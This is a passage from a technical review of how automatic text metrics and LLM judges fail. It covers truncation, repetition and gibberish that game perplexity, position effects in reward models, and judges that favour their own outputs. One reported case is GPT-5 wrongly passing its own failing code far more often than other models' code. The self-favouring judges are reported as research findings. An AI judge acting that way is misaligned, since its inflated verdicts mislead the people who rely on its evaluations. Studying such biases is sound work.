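Their truncation test removes a growing share of tokens from the end of each gold text. The shortened text loses information and usually breaks off mid-sentence. Both flaws should lower its score, but many metrics failed the test.

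A small example shows how this can happen with BERTScore. Suppose a summary and its reference each have three sentences of equal length. Treat each sentence as one unit, and suppose the three pairs have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. If someone cuts the summary's third sentence, the reference's third sentence is matched with the more similar of the remaining two, with a score of, say, 0.4.

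| | Full summary | Third sentence cut |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3 = 0.70 | (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.80 |
| Recall | (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3 = 0.70 | (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4)/3 = 0.67 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Precision rises because it no longer includes the weakest sentence, and recall barely drops because the replacement match is nearly as good as the lost one. F therefore rises, and it would fall only if the replacement match scored below about 0.27.

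In the earlier example, "snow shut colleges", the cut lowered F because the deleted word had matched well (0.80) and the best substitute scored only 0.50. Truncation raises F when the deleted ending matched poorly.

He et al. think this is typical of news summaries. Different people who summarize an article tend to agree on what comes first, but their choices diverge later. As He et al. removed more text, BERTScore's precision rose, its recall fell, and its F score did not decrease as it should have.

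BARTScore's precision and faithfulness variants have a similar weakness because they average log-probability over the tokens of the scored text. For example, a summary of three equally long sentences whose tokens average −1.0, −1.3 and −1.9 scores −1.4. Without its last sentence it scores −1.15, which is better. Cutting text raises the average whenever the removed tokens were less probable than the rest. The recall variant instead measures how probable the reference is given the summary, so a summary with less information makes the reference harder to predict.

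On news summaries, the following metrics failed the truncation test:

- BERTScore's precision and F
- BARTScore's precision and faithfulness variants
- ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L
- UniEval's overall score

Some metrics also failed on translated TED talks, including the reference-free version of PRISM, a metric that uses the probabilities of a multilingual translation model. The reference-free version of COMET failed on at least one of these two datasets, but ordinary COMET, which uses a reference, passed on both.

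On the Wikipedia passages, the MAUVE score with GPT-2 dropped sharply at the smallest cut and then barely changed as more text was removed. This pattern, which He and colleagues attribute to GPT-2's focus on nearby text, also fits the idea that the score depends mainly on whether a passage ends with a full stop, because cutting more text makes little difference once the full stop is gone. Perplexity passed, but it penalised truncation only slightly.

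### Why single-sentence translations hid the problem

No metric failed the truncation test on the WMT translations, most of which are single sentences. The two human translations of a WMT sentence usually differ by only a few tokens, so there is no poorly matched ending whose removal would raise precision. If the three parts in the example above had all matched at 0.98, cutting the last one would have left precision at 0.98 but lowered recall to 0.79 and F to 0.87.

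News summaries vary widely even when people write them. The gold summaries had a ROUGE-L score of only 0.286 against the ten human references. A test on WMT sentences alone would have found no problem with how BERTScore handles missing endings, and would not have warned users about the problem in summaries.

BLEU's brevity penalty guards directly against missing endings. If a translation as long as its reference loses its last fifth, the penalty alone lowers its score by 22%.

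He and colleagues advise users either to report precision, recall and F separately or to give recall more weight in F. The usual way to do the latter is

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

where β = 1 gives the ordinary F and larger values favour recall. With β = 2, the three-sentence example falls from 0.70 to 0.69. The direction is now right, but the drop is so small that a user could easily overlook it. Separate figures make the problem much clearer: a precision of 0.80 beside a recall of 0.67 suggests that something is missing.

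Recall isn't sufficient by itself either. BARTScore's recall variant handled truncation well but failed the sentence-switching test and several tests that removed small words such as prepositions. A score that measures only how much of the reference a text covers also does not penalize extra material. He et al. therefore recommend combining the recall variant with the others.

### Judges that compare a good answer with a damaged copy

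A judge doesn't compute an average over tokens, so it need not share these weaknesses. BabelJudge, described in the previous section, is one of the few tests of a judge on the same kinds of damage. KC ran it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model compressed to run on an ordinary Apple computer. The test took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged each answer in five ways, at two severities. Truncation, for example, removed the last 30% or 60% of an answer's sentences. The model compared each damaged answer with the original in both orders, which gave 200 verdicts per language.

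| Language | Verdicts for the undamaged answer | Same verdict in both orders | Padding verdicts for the padded copy | Reliability score R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25.0% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 17.5% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 17.5% | 0.550 |

KC gives a separate result only for padding. The overall accuracy combines verdicts on truncated and shuffled answers with those on corrupted numbers and deleted names, so a judge that caught every missing ending but few wrong numbers could have the same accuracy as one that did the reverse. The experiment shows that the model often preferred damaged answers, but not how often it preferred truncated ones.

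The table's figures are consistent with a judge that never declared a tie. If so, the table implies that the judge preferred the damaged copy in 21% of English verdicts on the four kinds of damage other than padding, compared with 14% in Hindi, 24% in Arabic and 38% in Swahili. Except in Hindi, these rates are higher than those for padding, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain most of the mistakes.

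Swahili looks by far the worst, though KC's comparison of the judge's consistency there to flipping a coin is a little harsh. On the same assumption, the judge chose the undamaged answer in both orders for 40 of the 100 pairs, compared with 63 for English and about 25 expected from coin flips. KC's text gives the gap in R between Hindi and Swahili as 23 points, but the two scores, 0.714 and 0.550, differ by about 16.

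The padding rates are based on 40 verdicts per language. The judge gave the wrong verdict on padded copies 3 times in English and 10 times in Hindi. Each figure comes from only ten original answers, so a few unusual texts could account for the difference. These errors lowered R only through accuracy and consistency. The formula's separate penalty for padding applies only to rates above 50%, and no rate was that high.

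Shuffling may also leave some pairs with two identical answers. An answer with one sentence can't be reordered, and KC describes the procedure as reordering sentences with a probability equal to the severity, 0.3 or 0.6, so longer answers may stay the same too. The scoring would still count one of the identical answers as correct, which would lower accuracy and consistency even if the judge made no errors.

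### Cut-off answers and current judges

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used five much stronger judges to score answers from an AI coach for dental hygiene students on a scale from 0 to 1. Two versions of the coach, both built on the small model Qwen3-8B, had produced 35 answers that were cut off at the length limit of 1,536 tokens and 365 that weren't. Each pair of scores below gives the average for the cut-off answers first.

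| Judge | Relevance | Following instructions | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.436 / 0.981 | 0.271 / 0.955 | 0.829 / 0.846 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.479 / 0.988 | 0.714 / 0.991 | 0.807 / 0.781 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.607 / 0.990 | 0.636 / 0.816 | 0.800 / 0.854 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 / 0.998 | 0.629 / 0.992 | 0.892 / 0.939 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.979 / 0.992 | 0.693 / 0.864 | 0.914 / 0.947 |

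GPT-6.1 Sol rated the cut-off answers slightly higher for completeness, which DeShong and colleagues count as a failure. But nearly all of these answers reached the length limit because the coach finished its feedback and then added repeated, unrelated or invented text. Such an answer can contain every important clinical point, so the judge may have been right to give it credit for completeness and take off marks elsewhere.

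More troubling, Granite's relevance score barely moved even though most of the 35 answers ended in rambling. The other four judges lowered their relevance scores by 0.37 to 0.55. This is good evidence that most of these judges penalize a bad ending, but little evidence of how they treat a missing one. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the cut-off answers and the others respond to different questions, and the sample of 35 is small.

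### Does a judge miss errors in the middle of a long answer?

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) directly tested how an error's position affects reward models, which score or rank answers so that developers can train other models towards the better ones. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 requests at eight lengths each, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of every answer, inserting a false statement or a harmful phrase into one and a true or harmless counterpart at the same place in the other. Without the counterpart, a reward model could have picked the right copy just by detecting an interruption in the text.

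An answer of 1,000 tokens had one insertion point, and an answer of 8,000 tokens had eight. That makes 36 pairs for each request and kind of error, and 7,200 pairs in total. A model succeeds on a pair if it prefers the copy without the error.

GPT-4o, used as a judge that gave its verdict in words, was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally less accurate on longer ones. It missed errors in the middle of an answer more often than errors near the beginning or end. Huang and colleagues connect this to "lost in the middle", the earlier finding that language models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt.

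The other model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, has an extra layer that outputs a number instead of text. Text length had little effect on its accuracy, but it was most accurate when the error came late. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is due to its training. The pairs of texts that such models learn from begin with the same request and differ only afterwards, so the later part may come to matter more. Another possible reason is that models of this type usually compute their score from the embedding of the last token. MAUVE also uses the last token's embedding, and with GPT-2 it too missed damage early in the text.

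This is the closest available test of the question, and it supports a real effect for GPT-4o. But it covers only one general-purpose judge, in a version from August 2024, and the researchers added the errors to finished answers as separate statements. A mistake that runs through an argument might be easier to notice because later sentences depend on it, or harder because the surrounding text agrees with it.

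### Early distractions in a chain of reasoning

In one experiment, irrelevant statements affected LLM judges more at the start of the reasoning than at the end. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had LLMs judge whether short answers to factual questions were correct, given the reasoning that had led to each answer. They then inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start or end of the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers each judge accepted.

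| Judge | Original reasoning | Irrelevant facts at the start | Irrelevant facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

All six models accepted fewer answers when the facts came first. Acceptance rates differed between the two positions by 25 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and about 21 for GPT-4o. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who loses trust in an argument that goes wrong at the start.

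The inserted facts were true and left the final answer unchanged, so a judge of the answer's correctness had no reason to change its verdict. By that standard, the drops in acceptance show brittleness rather than missed errors, and an early distraction caused larger drops than a late one. A lower acceptance rate doesn't always mean worse judging, though. Only 44.8% of the answers were correct, so Qwen3-8B had been accepting far too many before the insertions. DeepSeek-V3.1, however, ended up rejecting almost all of them.

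The position of false statements had a similar effect. When all four inserted statements were false, Qwen3-8B accepted 47.6% of answers with the errors at the start and 76.2% with them at the end. The judges had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to judges that reason before deciding.

### Evidence from proofreading and search

A related task, finding errors in long documents, gives some evidence that models are weaker in the middle of a text. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, and asked models to list them. Of the nine models with separate results for the beginning, middle and end of the documents, seven did best at the end and six did worst in the middle. Qwen3-14B, one of those six, scored 22.67 for errors at the beginning, 13.07 in the middle and 20.63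 at the end.

GPT-3.5-turbo showed the opposite pattern, scoring 11.06 in the middle and less than 4 at either end. Most of the nine models are small or old and scored low at every position, so differences of a few points may be noise. The errors also differed between parts of the documents. If harder kinds happened to fall in the middle, that position would look worse than it is. Huang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping the kinds of error and the underlying answer the same across positions.

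Position may matter less to newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2.

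Using a larger model didn't fully eliminate the gap. Averaged over four languages, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 4.1 points, the same as that of Qwen3-8B, which has a tiny fraction of its parameters. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap reached 6.2 points.

The question told these models what to look for, whereas a model judging a long answer has no such guide to the errors in that answer. Nobody appears to have repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment with a leading judge from 2026, so it is still unclear whether the weakness they found in GPT-4o for the middle of a text has shrunk, as the gaps in document search have.

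## Probability-based scores: repetition, stock phrases and favour for the metric's own model

Cutting improbable words from the end of a text raises its average log-probability, and so does adding probable words. A text of twenty tokens whose log-probabilities average −3 (a typical probability of about 5% per token) has a perplexity of $e^{3}$, or about 20. Adding twenty repeated tokens that average −0.5 (a typical probability of 61%) raises the overall average to −1.75 and lowers perplexity to $e^{1.75}$, or about 5.8. The text is worse, however, because half of it is now padding.

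Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them would remove this reward, since every extra token would lower the total. But He and colleagues point out that a sum would also favour very short texts.

### Repeating the last four words

He et al. appended 10, 20 or 30 copies of each text's last four words. Lower perplexity is better, while higher scores are better for the other metrics.

| Metric | Original | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
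|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity, Wikipedia | 21.8 | 15.5 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| RoBERTa perplexity, Wikipedia | 2.64 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| BARTScore precision, summaries | −2.72 | −2.12 | −1.68 | −1.45 |
| BARTScore recall, summaries | −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| BARTScore F, translations | −2.17 | −1.89 | −1.72 | −1.65 |
| BLEURT, translations | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

When the closing phrase of one of the paragraphs, "hard to miss," was repeated, GPT-2 gave the first repeat a slightly higher probability than the original, and the probability kept rising with further copies. RoBERTa's version of perplexity hides one token at a time and measures that token's probability given all the others. This doesn't solve the problem, because the neighbouring copies make the hidden token easy to guess.

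BARTScore's recall variant averages over the reference's tokens, so the repeats hardly changed its score, but this also means it doesn't penalise them. BLEURT, which is trained on human ratings, gave the repeated text a lower score, but that score partly recovered as the number of copies grew.

### Random strings of common phrases

A text can score well on these metrics without repeating itself. He et al. collected the most frequent four-word sequences in Wikipedia text and joined randomly chosen ones into 256-token strings. A typical string contains runs like "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". The table compares these strings with real paragraphs.

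| Measure | Real paragraphs | Ten commonest phrases | Fifty commonest | Hundred commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 25.6 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| RoBERTa perplexity | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Repeated four-word sequences | 2% | 54% | 20% | 12% |

GPT-2 gave all three kinds of nonsense better scores than the real paragraphs, and RoBERTa did so for the first two. With three-word phrases, GPT-2 also ranked the real paragraphs first once the list reached a hundred phrases, so the failure depends on how common and how long the phrases are.

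The token-by-token probabilities explain the result. The first word of a new phrase is hard to predict, but after "in the middle", the word "of" is nearly certain. A reader who knew the ten phrases would have to guess only once every four words, with a one-in-ten chance of being right, which gives a perplexity of $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.8. GPT-2's 4.5 isn't far above that. In real prose, uncertainty is spread much more evenly because the writer keeps saying new things.

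The same strings didn't get inflated scores from the translation and summarization metrics. He et al. suggest this is because those metrics also compare the text with a source or reference, which random phrases match poorly.

Their remedy is to report a measure of diversity alongside perplexity, such as the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. In the repetition test, this share rose from under 1% to 38% after thirty copies. It also detects the random phrases (last row of the table).

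### When the diversity measure fails too

This advice still matters because perplexity is the standard score for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it one token at a time. Researchers generally can't compute the exact probability that such a model gives to a text, so they measure the perplexity of its samples under another model, usually GPT-2 Large from 2019. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) explain in *Generative Frontiers* that researchers chose GPT-2 Large because small diffusion models usually train on OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data.

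Many papers also report *unigram entropy*, which is high when a text uses many different tokens about equally often. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built four generators that write gibberish and need no training, and scored them alongside trained models. One of the four nearly repeats the frequent-phrase test. Three of the four appear at the bottom of this table.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Entropy | MAUVE |
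|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a trained diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| MDLM, a trained diffusion model | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| The 400 commonest tokens in a fixed cycle | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Random tokens, with the second half copying the first | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Random five-token phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |

The fixed cycle has better perplexity than Plaid and higher entropy than real text, even though every sample is the same list of words. MAUVE handles early errors poorly, but it scored each of these generators near zero.

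A standard identity shows why perplexity rewards such output. If G is the generator, R the scoring model and L the length of the texts, then

$$\log \text{perplexity}=\frac{1}{L}\Big[H(G)+\mathrm{KL}(G|R)\Big]$$

H(G) is the entropy of the generator's whole output, which is zero if it always writes the same text. The second term measures how far the generator departs from the scoring model. Suppose R gives three texts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A generator that copies those proportions gets an average negative log-probability of 1.03. One that always writes the first text gets a better score, 0.69, despite having no variety.

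Unigram entropy can't replace H(G), because it is computed on each text separately. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) replaced a growing share of a sample with copies of a single text. Perplexity improved and unigram entropy didn't change. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves more generally that, for any collection of equally long texts, a generator that writes at most three of them can match the collection's perplexity and average entropy exactly. Each text is a point on a chart of log-perplexity against entropy, and a generator's score is a weighted average of its points. Any such average lies inside a triangle formed by three of those points.

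Current practice partly follows He and colleagues' recommendation. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports perplexity, unigram entropy and repeated four-word sequences together, and doesn't count a result as the best if its entropy is below 5. These checks would catch all the gibberish in the table. About 60% of the four-token sequences in the fixed cycle and half of those in the copied text are repeats, and the random phrases have too little entropy. The checks would still pass a generator that wrote one good article over and over. Detecting that requires comparing samples, for example with MAUVE or by measuring each text's overlap with the others.

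Pynadath and colleagues propose another safeguard, aimed at ordinary models. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and small changes to it can reverse which of two models has the lower perplexity. They therefore run each model at many temperatures and compare perplexities at the same unigram entropy. This is fairer than comparing the models at two arbitrary temperatures, but it still misses copies because unigram entropy does not detect them.

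### Repetition in real model output

*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect without planted errors. In the output of the diffusion model ELF-B, an average of 7.28% of four-word sequences were repeats, and 90% of samples were more repetitive than nearly all of a set of BBC articles. More repetitive samples had better perplexity. A change to the sampling procedure reduced the repeats to 4.48% and left a grammar score about the same, but made perplexity worse.

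This also happens with a scorer much newer than GPT-2. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) scored two diffusion models with both GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-8B-Base. DiDi-Instruct had a lower perplexity than the older MDLM under both scorers in all eight settings, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7. Another language model, which judged the quality of the same texts, rated MDLM higher in seven settings and equal in the eighth. DiDi-Instruct often repeats chunks of sensible sentences, which Amin and colleagues think may explain the disagreement. Because the quality ratings come from a language model and cover 40 texts per model and setting, they are weaker evidence than a human comparison would be.

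Perplexity has some value for comparing trained models. Franca and Tong had nine people compare 35-word openings from twelve trained models. Their published figures give a Spearman correlation of 0.66 between low perplexity and the human ratings, almost the same as the 0.67 for the best of their judges. Much of the disagreement comes from one model, CoBit-M, which has the lowest perplexity of the twelve but ranks ninth with people. But 35 words are too few to show much repetition, and a reader who sees one text at a time can't notice that a model keeps writing similar texts.

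### Scoring text from the metric's own model

The second term of the identity creates a different problem because it is zero when the generator and the scoring model are the same. A model therefore tends to assign higher probability to its own text than to equally varied text from other sources.

He et al. tested this with three sizes of GPT-2. They trained each further on Wikipedia text, had it continue Wikipedia prompts, and measured the perplexity of the results under the original models. They also used OPT-2.7b, a larger model from outside the GPT-2 family. The best value in each column is in bold.

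| Text from | Scored by GPT-2 small | Scored by GPT-2 medium | Scored by GPT-2 large | Scored by OPT-2.7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | **21.08** | 23.20 | 22.87 | 24.24 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24.35 | **17.48** | 18.56 | 19.08 |
| GPT-2 large | 24.36 | 19.06 | **15.04** | **17.20** |

GPT-2 small ranked the smallest generator as the best. OPT, an outside model, ranked the generators in the opposite order, which is also what researchers would expect from their sizes. He et al. didn't collect human ratings, so the only evidence that GPT-2 small's ranking is wrong is OPT's ranking and that expectation.

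For summaries, they built versions of BARTScore on two sizes of BART and two sizes of T5, all trained on news summaries. The scores measure how probable a summary is given the article, and higher is better.

| Summaries from | Scored by BART-base | Scored by BART-large | Scored by T5-small | Scored by T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | **−0.270** | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | **−0.278** | −0.397 | −0.344 |
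| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | **−0.227** | −0.331 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | **−0.226** |

Each of the four scoring models ranks its own summaries highest, by a margin of 0.08 to 0.13. Even without human ratings, we can tell that at least three of them are wrong about which generator is best.

He et al. say that models also favour other sizes of their own family, but the table supports this only weakly. BART-large scored BART-base's summaries about 0.03 above T5's. For BART-base and T5-base, the family advantage is less than 0.01, and T5-small scored BART-base's summaries slightly higher than T5-base's.

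The large lead for a model's own summaries is unsurprising. The generators used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for one with a high probability given the article, and the metric measures that same probability. A reference-based score avoids this overlap by measuring how probable the summary is given a reference text that the generator never saw. With a reference-based BARTScore, the four generators scored between −3.762 and −3.847, and the ranking mixed the families: BART-large, T5-base, BART-base, T5-small. But that scorer is built on BART-large, so BART-large's first place could still reflect some favour.

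*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023), a larger follow-up with similar results, tested 20 probability-based scorers, including versions of BART, T5, GPT-2 and GPT-3, on summaries of 500 articles from each of two news datasets. Scorers tended to give higher scores to summaries from their own model, most clearly when the size and training data also matched. The effect was stronger when no reference summary was used. Training data sometimes mattered more than model family. For example, T5 models trained on one-sentence summaries scored the output of BART models trained on the same kind of summary above that of untuned T5.

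Liu and colleagues also looked at summaries that experts had rated. BART's and T5's had nearly the same average rating, 4.57 and 4.52 out of 5, but each model's summaries did better with scorers based on that model. Length may explain part of the apparent favour for BART, because it wrote some of the longest summaries and many of the BART and GPT scorers gave long summaries higher scores. The rated set covered only 100 articles.

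### Newer models and remedies

The direct retests still use old models. Kornhardt and colleagues report that GPT-2 Large assigns a perplexity of 7.5 to its own text and 8.5 to text from the larger GPT-2 XL. This agrees with He and colleagues' result, but again there are no human ratings.

*ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence for newer models, using BARTScore-style metrics built on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. It measures how strongly a text's probability correlates with how much the metric overrates the text compared with people. On translations, the correlation rose from 0.252 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.463 for the largest, and from 0.212 to 0.352 for Llama. On summaries it rose only slightly. Some correlation is almost inevitable because the metric's score is itself a probability, but these figures give no reason to expect a bigger scoring model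 to remove the problem.

Wang and colleagues' remedy subtracts a tenth of a small model's probability from a large model's before taking the logarithm, which slightly lowers the score for words that any model could predict. With two Llama models, the correlation with overrating on summaries fell from 0.381 to 0.240, and agreement with people rose from 0.457 to 0.498. In translation without references, agreement hardly changed (0.566 to 0.572). The method probably wouldn't stop the repetition trick, because if both models are certain of a repeated word, the subtraction lowers its log-probability only from 0 to about −0.1, still far above the −3 of ordinary words in the opening example.

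The simplest precaution, which He and colleagues recommend, is to avoid scoring a system with the model it is built on and to add a reference-based metric when comparing systems from different families. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) instead uses "self-perplexity", in which the same model writes and scores the text, as a proxy for text quality. Human writing generally scores worst. The paper attributes this to how far human writing is from the model's usual patterns, and it advises against comparing the values across models.

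Low perplexity isn't a sign of quality even when it is measured with a model that didn't write the text. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), personal narratives written by people had a perplexity of 22.8 under the smallest GPT-2. Rewriting lowered it to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper treats the drop as a sign that the rewrites are more typical, and *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses perplexity under Llama-3-8B to measure how surprising a text is. Typicality and surprise are both closer than quality to what the perplexity formula computes.

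Prompted judges can also favour their own answers, and Pombal and colleagues sort outputs by perplexity to examine whether predictability explains this. Nobody appears to have repeated the self-evaluation experiment on log-probability scores with current models as both writers and scorers and with people rating the same texts.

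## Language-model judges that favour their own answers

When GPT-2 and BART scored their own text, the log-probability formula favoured it. A prompted judge returns a verdict instead of a log-probability, so it has no such built-in bias, but many judges still favour their own answers. Some of that preference is deserved, because a strong model usually writes better answers than a weak one. *Self-preference* is the undeserved part, and counting how often a judge votes for itself can't isolate it.

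*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such a count can mislead. Judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, so a different model from the same family represented its family. Qwen's judge supported its own family 16 percentage points more than it supported the others, while Yi's judge showed no favour. But Qwen's answers were also the strongest overall, and Yi's were the weakest.

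Awuni and colleagues then compared different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both gaps were 7.6 points. Across all four families, judges favoured their own family's answers by an average of 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

### Two early explanations

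Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between summaries. They could detect bias without human ratings because the judges' confidence in their own summaries over each other's added up to more than 100%. To take hypothetical figures, if GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with 70% confidence, and GPT-3.5 preferred its own to GPT-4's with 60%, at least one judge would have to be overrating its own summaries.

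The same models had to identify which of two summaries they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Training on examples from 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference.

The other explanation is familiarity. A 2024 study by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judges rated predictable, low-perplexity text more highly than people did, according to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so that text would score higher even if the model did not recognise it as its own.

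Awuni and colleagues' data suggest that familiarity plays a large part in judges' preference for answers from related models. The judges gave each token of those answers a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from other families. Adjusting for these probabilities reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The adjustment can't show that predictability was the cause, because related models also resemble each other in style and content.

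### Passing answers that failed

When a program can check an answer, a difference in taste is no excuse for a wrong verdict. Pombal and colleagues used this to test rubric-based judging. Let O(J, G) be the share of the criteria failed by generator G that judge J wrongly marks as passed. Their ratio compares a judge's leniency towards itself with its average leniency towards the set S of models from other families:

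$$\text{ratio}(J)=\frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G\in S}O(J,G)}$$

A value of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is lenient with everyone gets 1 too.

One of the benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, has programming problems with hidden tests. For each of 5,685 tests, the judge had to say whether a program passed, and running the program gave the correct answer. Code can also check IFEval's criteria, but not HealthBench's, so a majority vote of five judges was used as the correct answer for HealthBench. The table gives results for five of the twelve judges, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The two percentages are for LiveCodeBench.

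| Judge | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
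| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |

A ratio doesn't show how large the underlying rates are. A judge that passed 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' would also have a ratio of 20, but it would make only about two extra mistakes per hundred failures, whereas GPT-5 made 36. Llama 4 Maverick had a lower ratio than GPT-oss-120B (1.34 versus 5.97) but made more extra mistakes per hundred failures (20 versus 17).

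The effect on a benchmark score also depends on how often the model fails. GPT-5 failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests, and its 128 wrong passes would raise its pass rate from 94.1% to 96.3% if it never marked a pass as a failure. On IFEval, its ratio of 1.47 is based on only 7 wrong passes out of 32 failures, and the interval includes 1.

To check whether GPT-5's mistakes are simply harder to spot than those of weaker models, Pombal and colleagues used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5's ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.1 to 12.8), 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B (3.9 to 23.5) and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B (6.5 to 39.0). Difficulty therefore explains part of the original ratio of 20, but far from all of it. The check is imperfect because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one of which may be harder to spot.

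A model could also be a bad judge of its own code without favouring it. If it misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread the problem again when judging, and so approve the same mistake.

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues took the difference between a judge's score for a model and the majority's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference over all models to cancel out general leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points (10.3 to 11.6), GPT-5 by 4.6 (4.1 to 5.2) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5 (1.1 to 1.9). Gemma 3 12B lowered its own score by 2.1 points.

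The largest of these shifts probably overstates self-preference. Qwen3-30B, an unrelated judge, also raised Gemma 3 4B's score by 4.9 points. A lenient judge gives the most undeserved points to the models that fail the most criteria, and Gemma 3 4B was one of the weaker models. GPT-5's shift is more convincing evidence of self-preference because no other judge raised GPT-5's score by more than 1.9 points. That shift may understate the effect, since GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, had a vote in the majority. Without that vote, GPT-5's ratio rises from 1.54 to 1.67.

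Pombal and colleagues also tested the two early explanations, recognition and familiarity, on their nine open-weight judges. On code, the ratio was 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) for programs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) for those it failed to identify. This fits the recognition explanation, although a judge may also be more likely to claim programs that look correct to it. The code results gave less support to familiarity, since the ratio was still 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) among the quarter of programs that each judge found most predictable.

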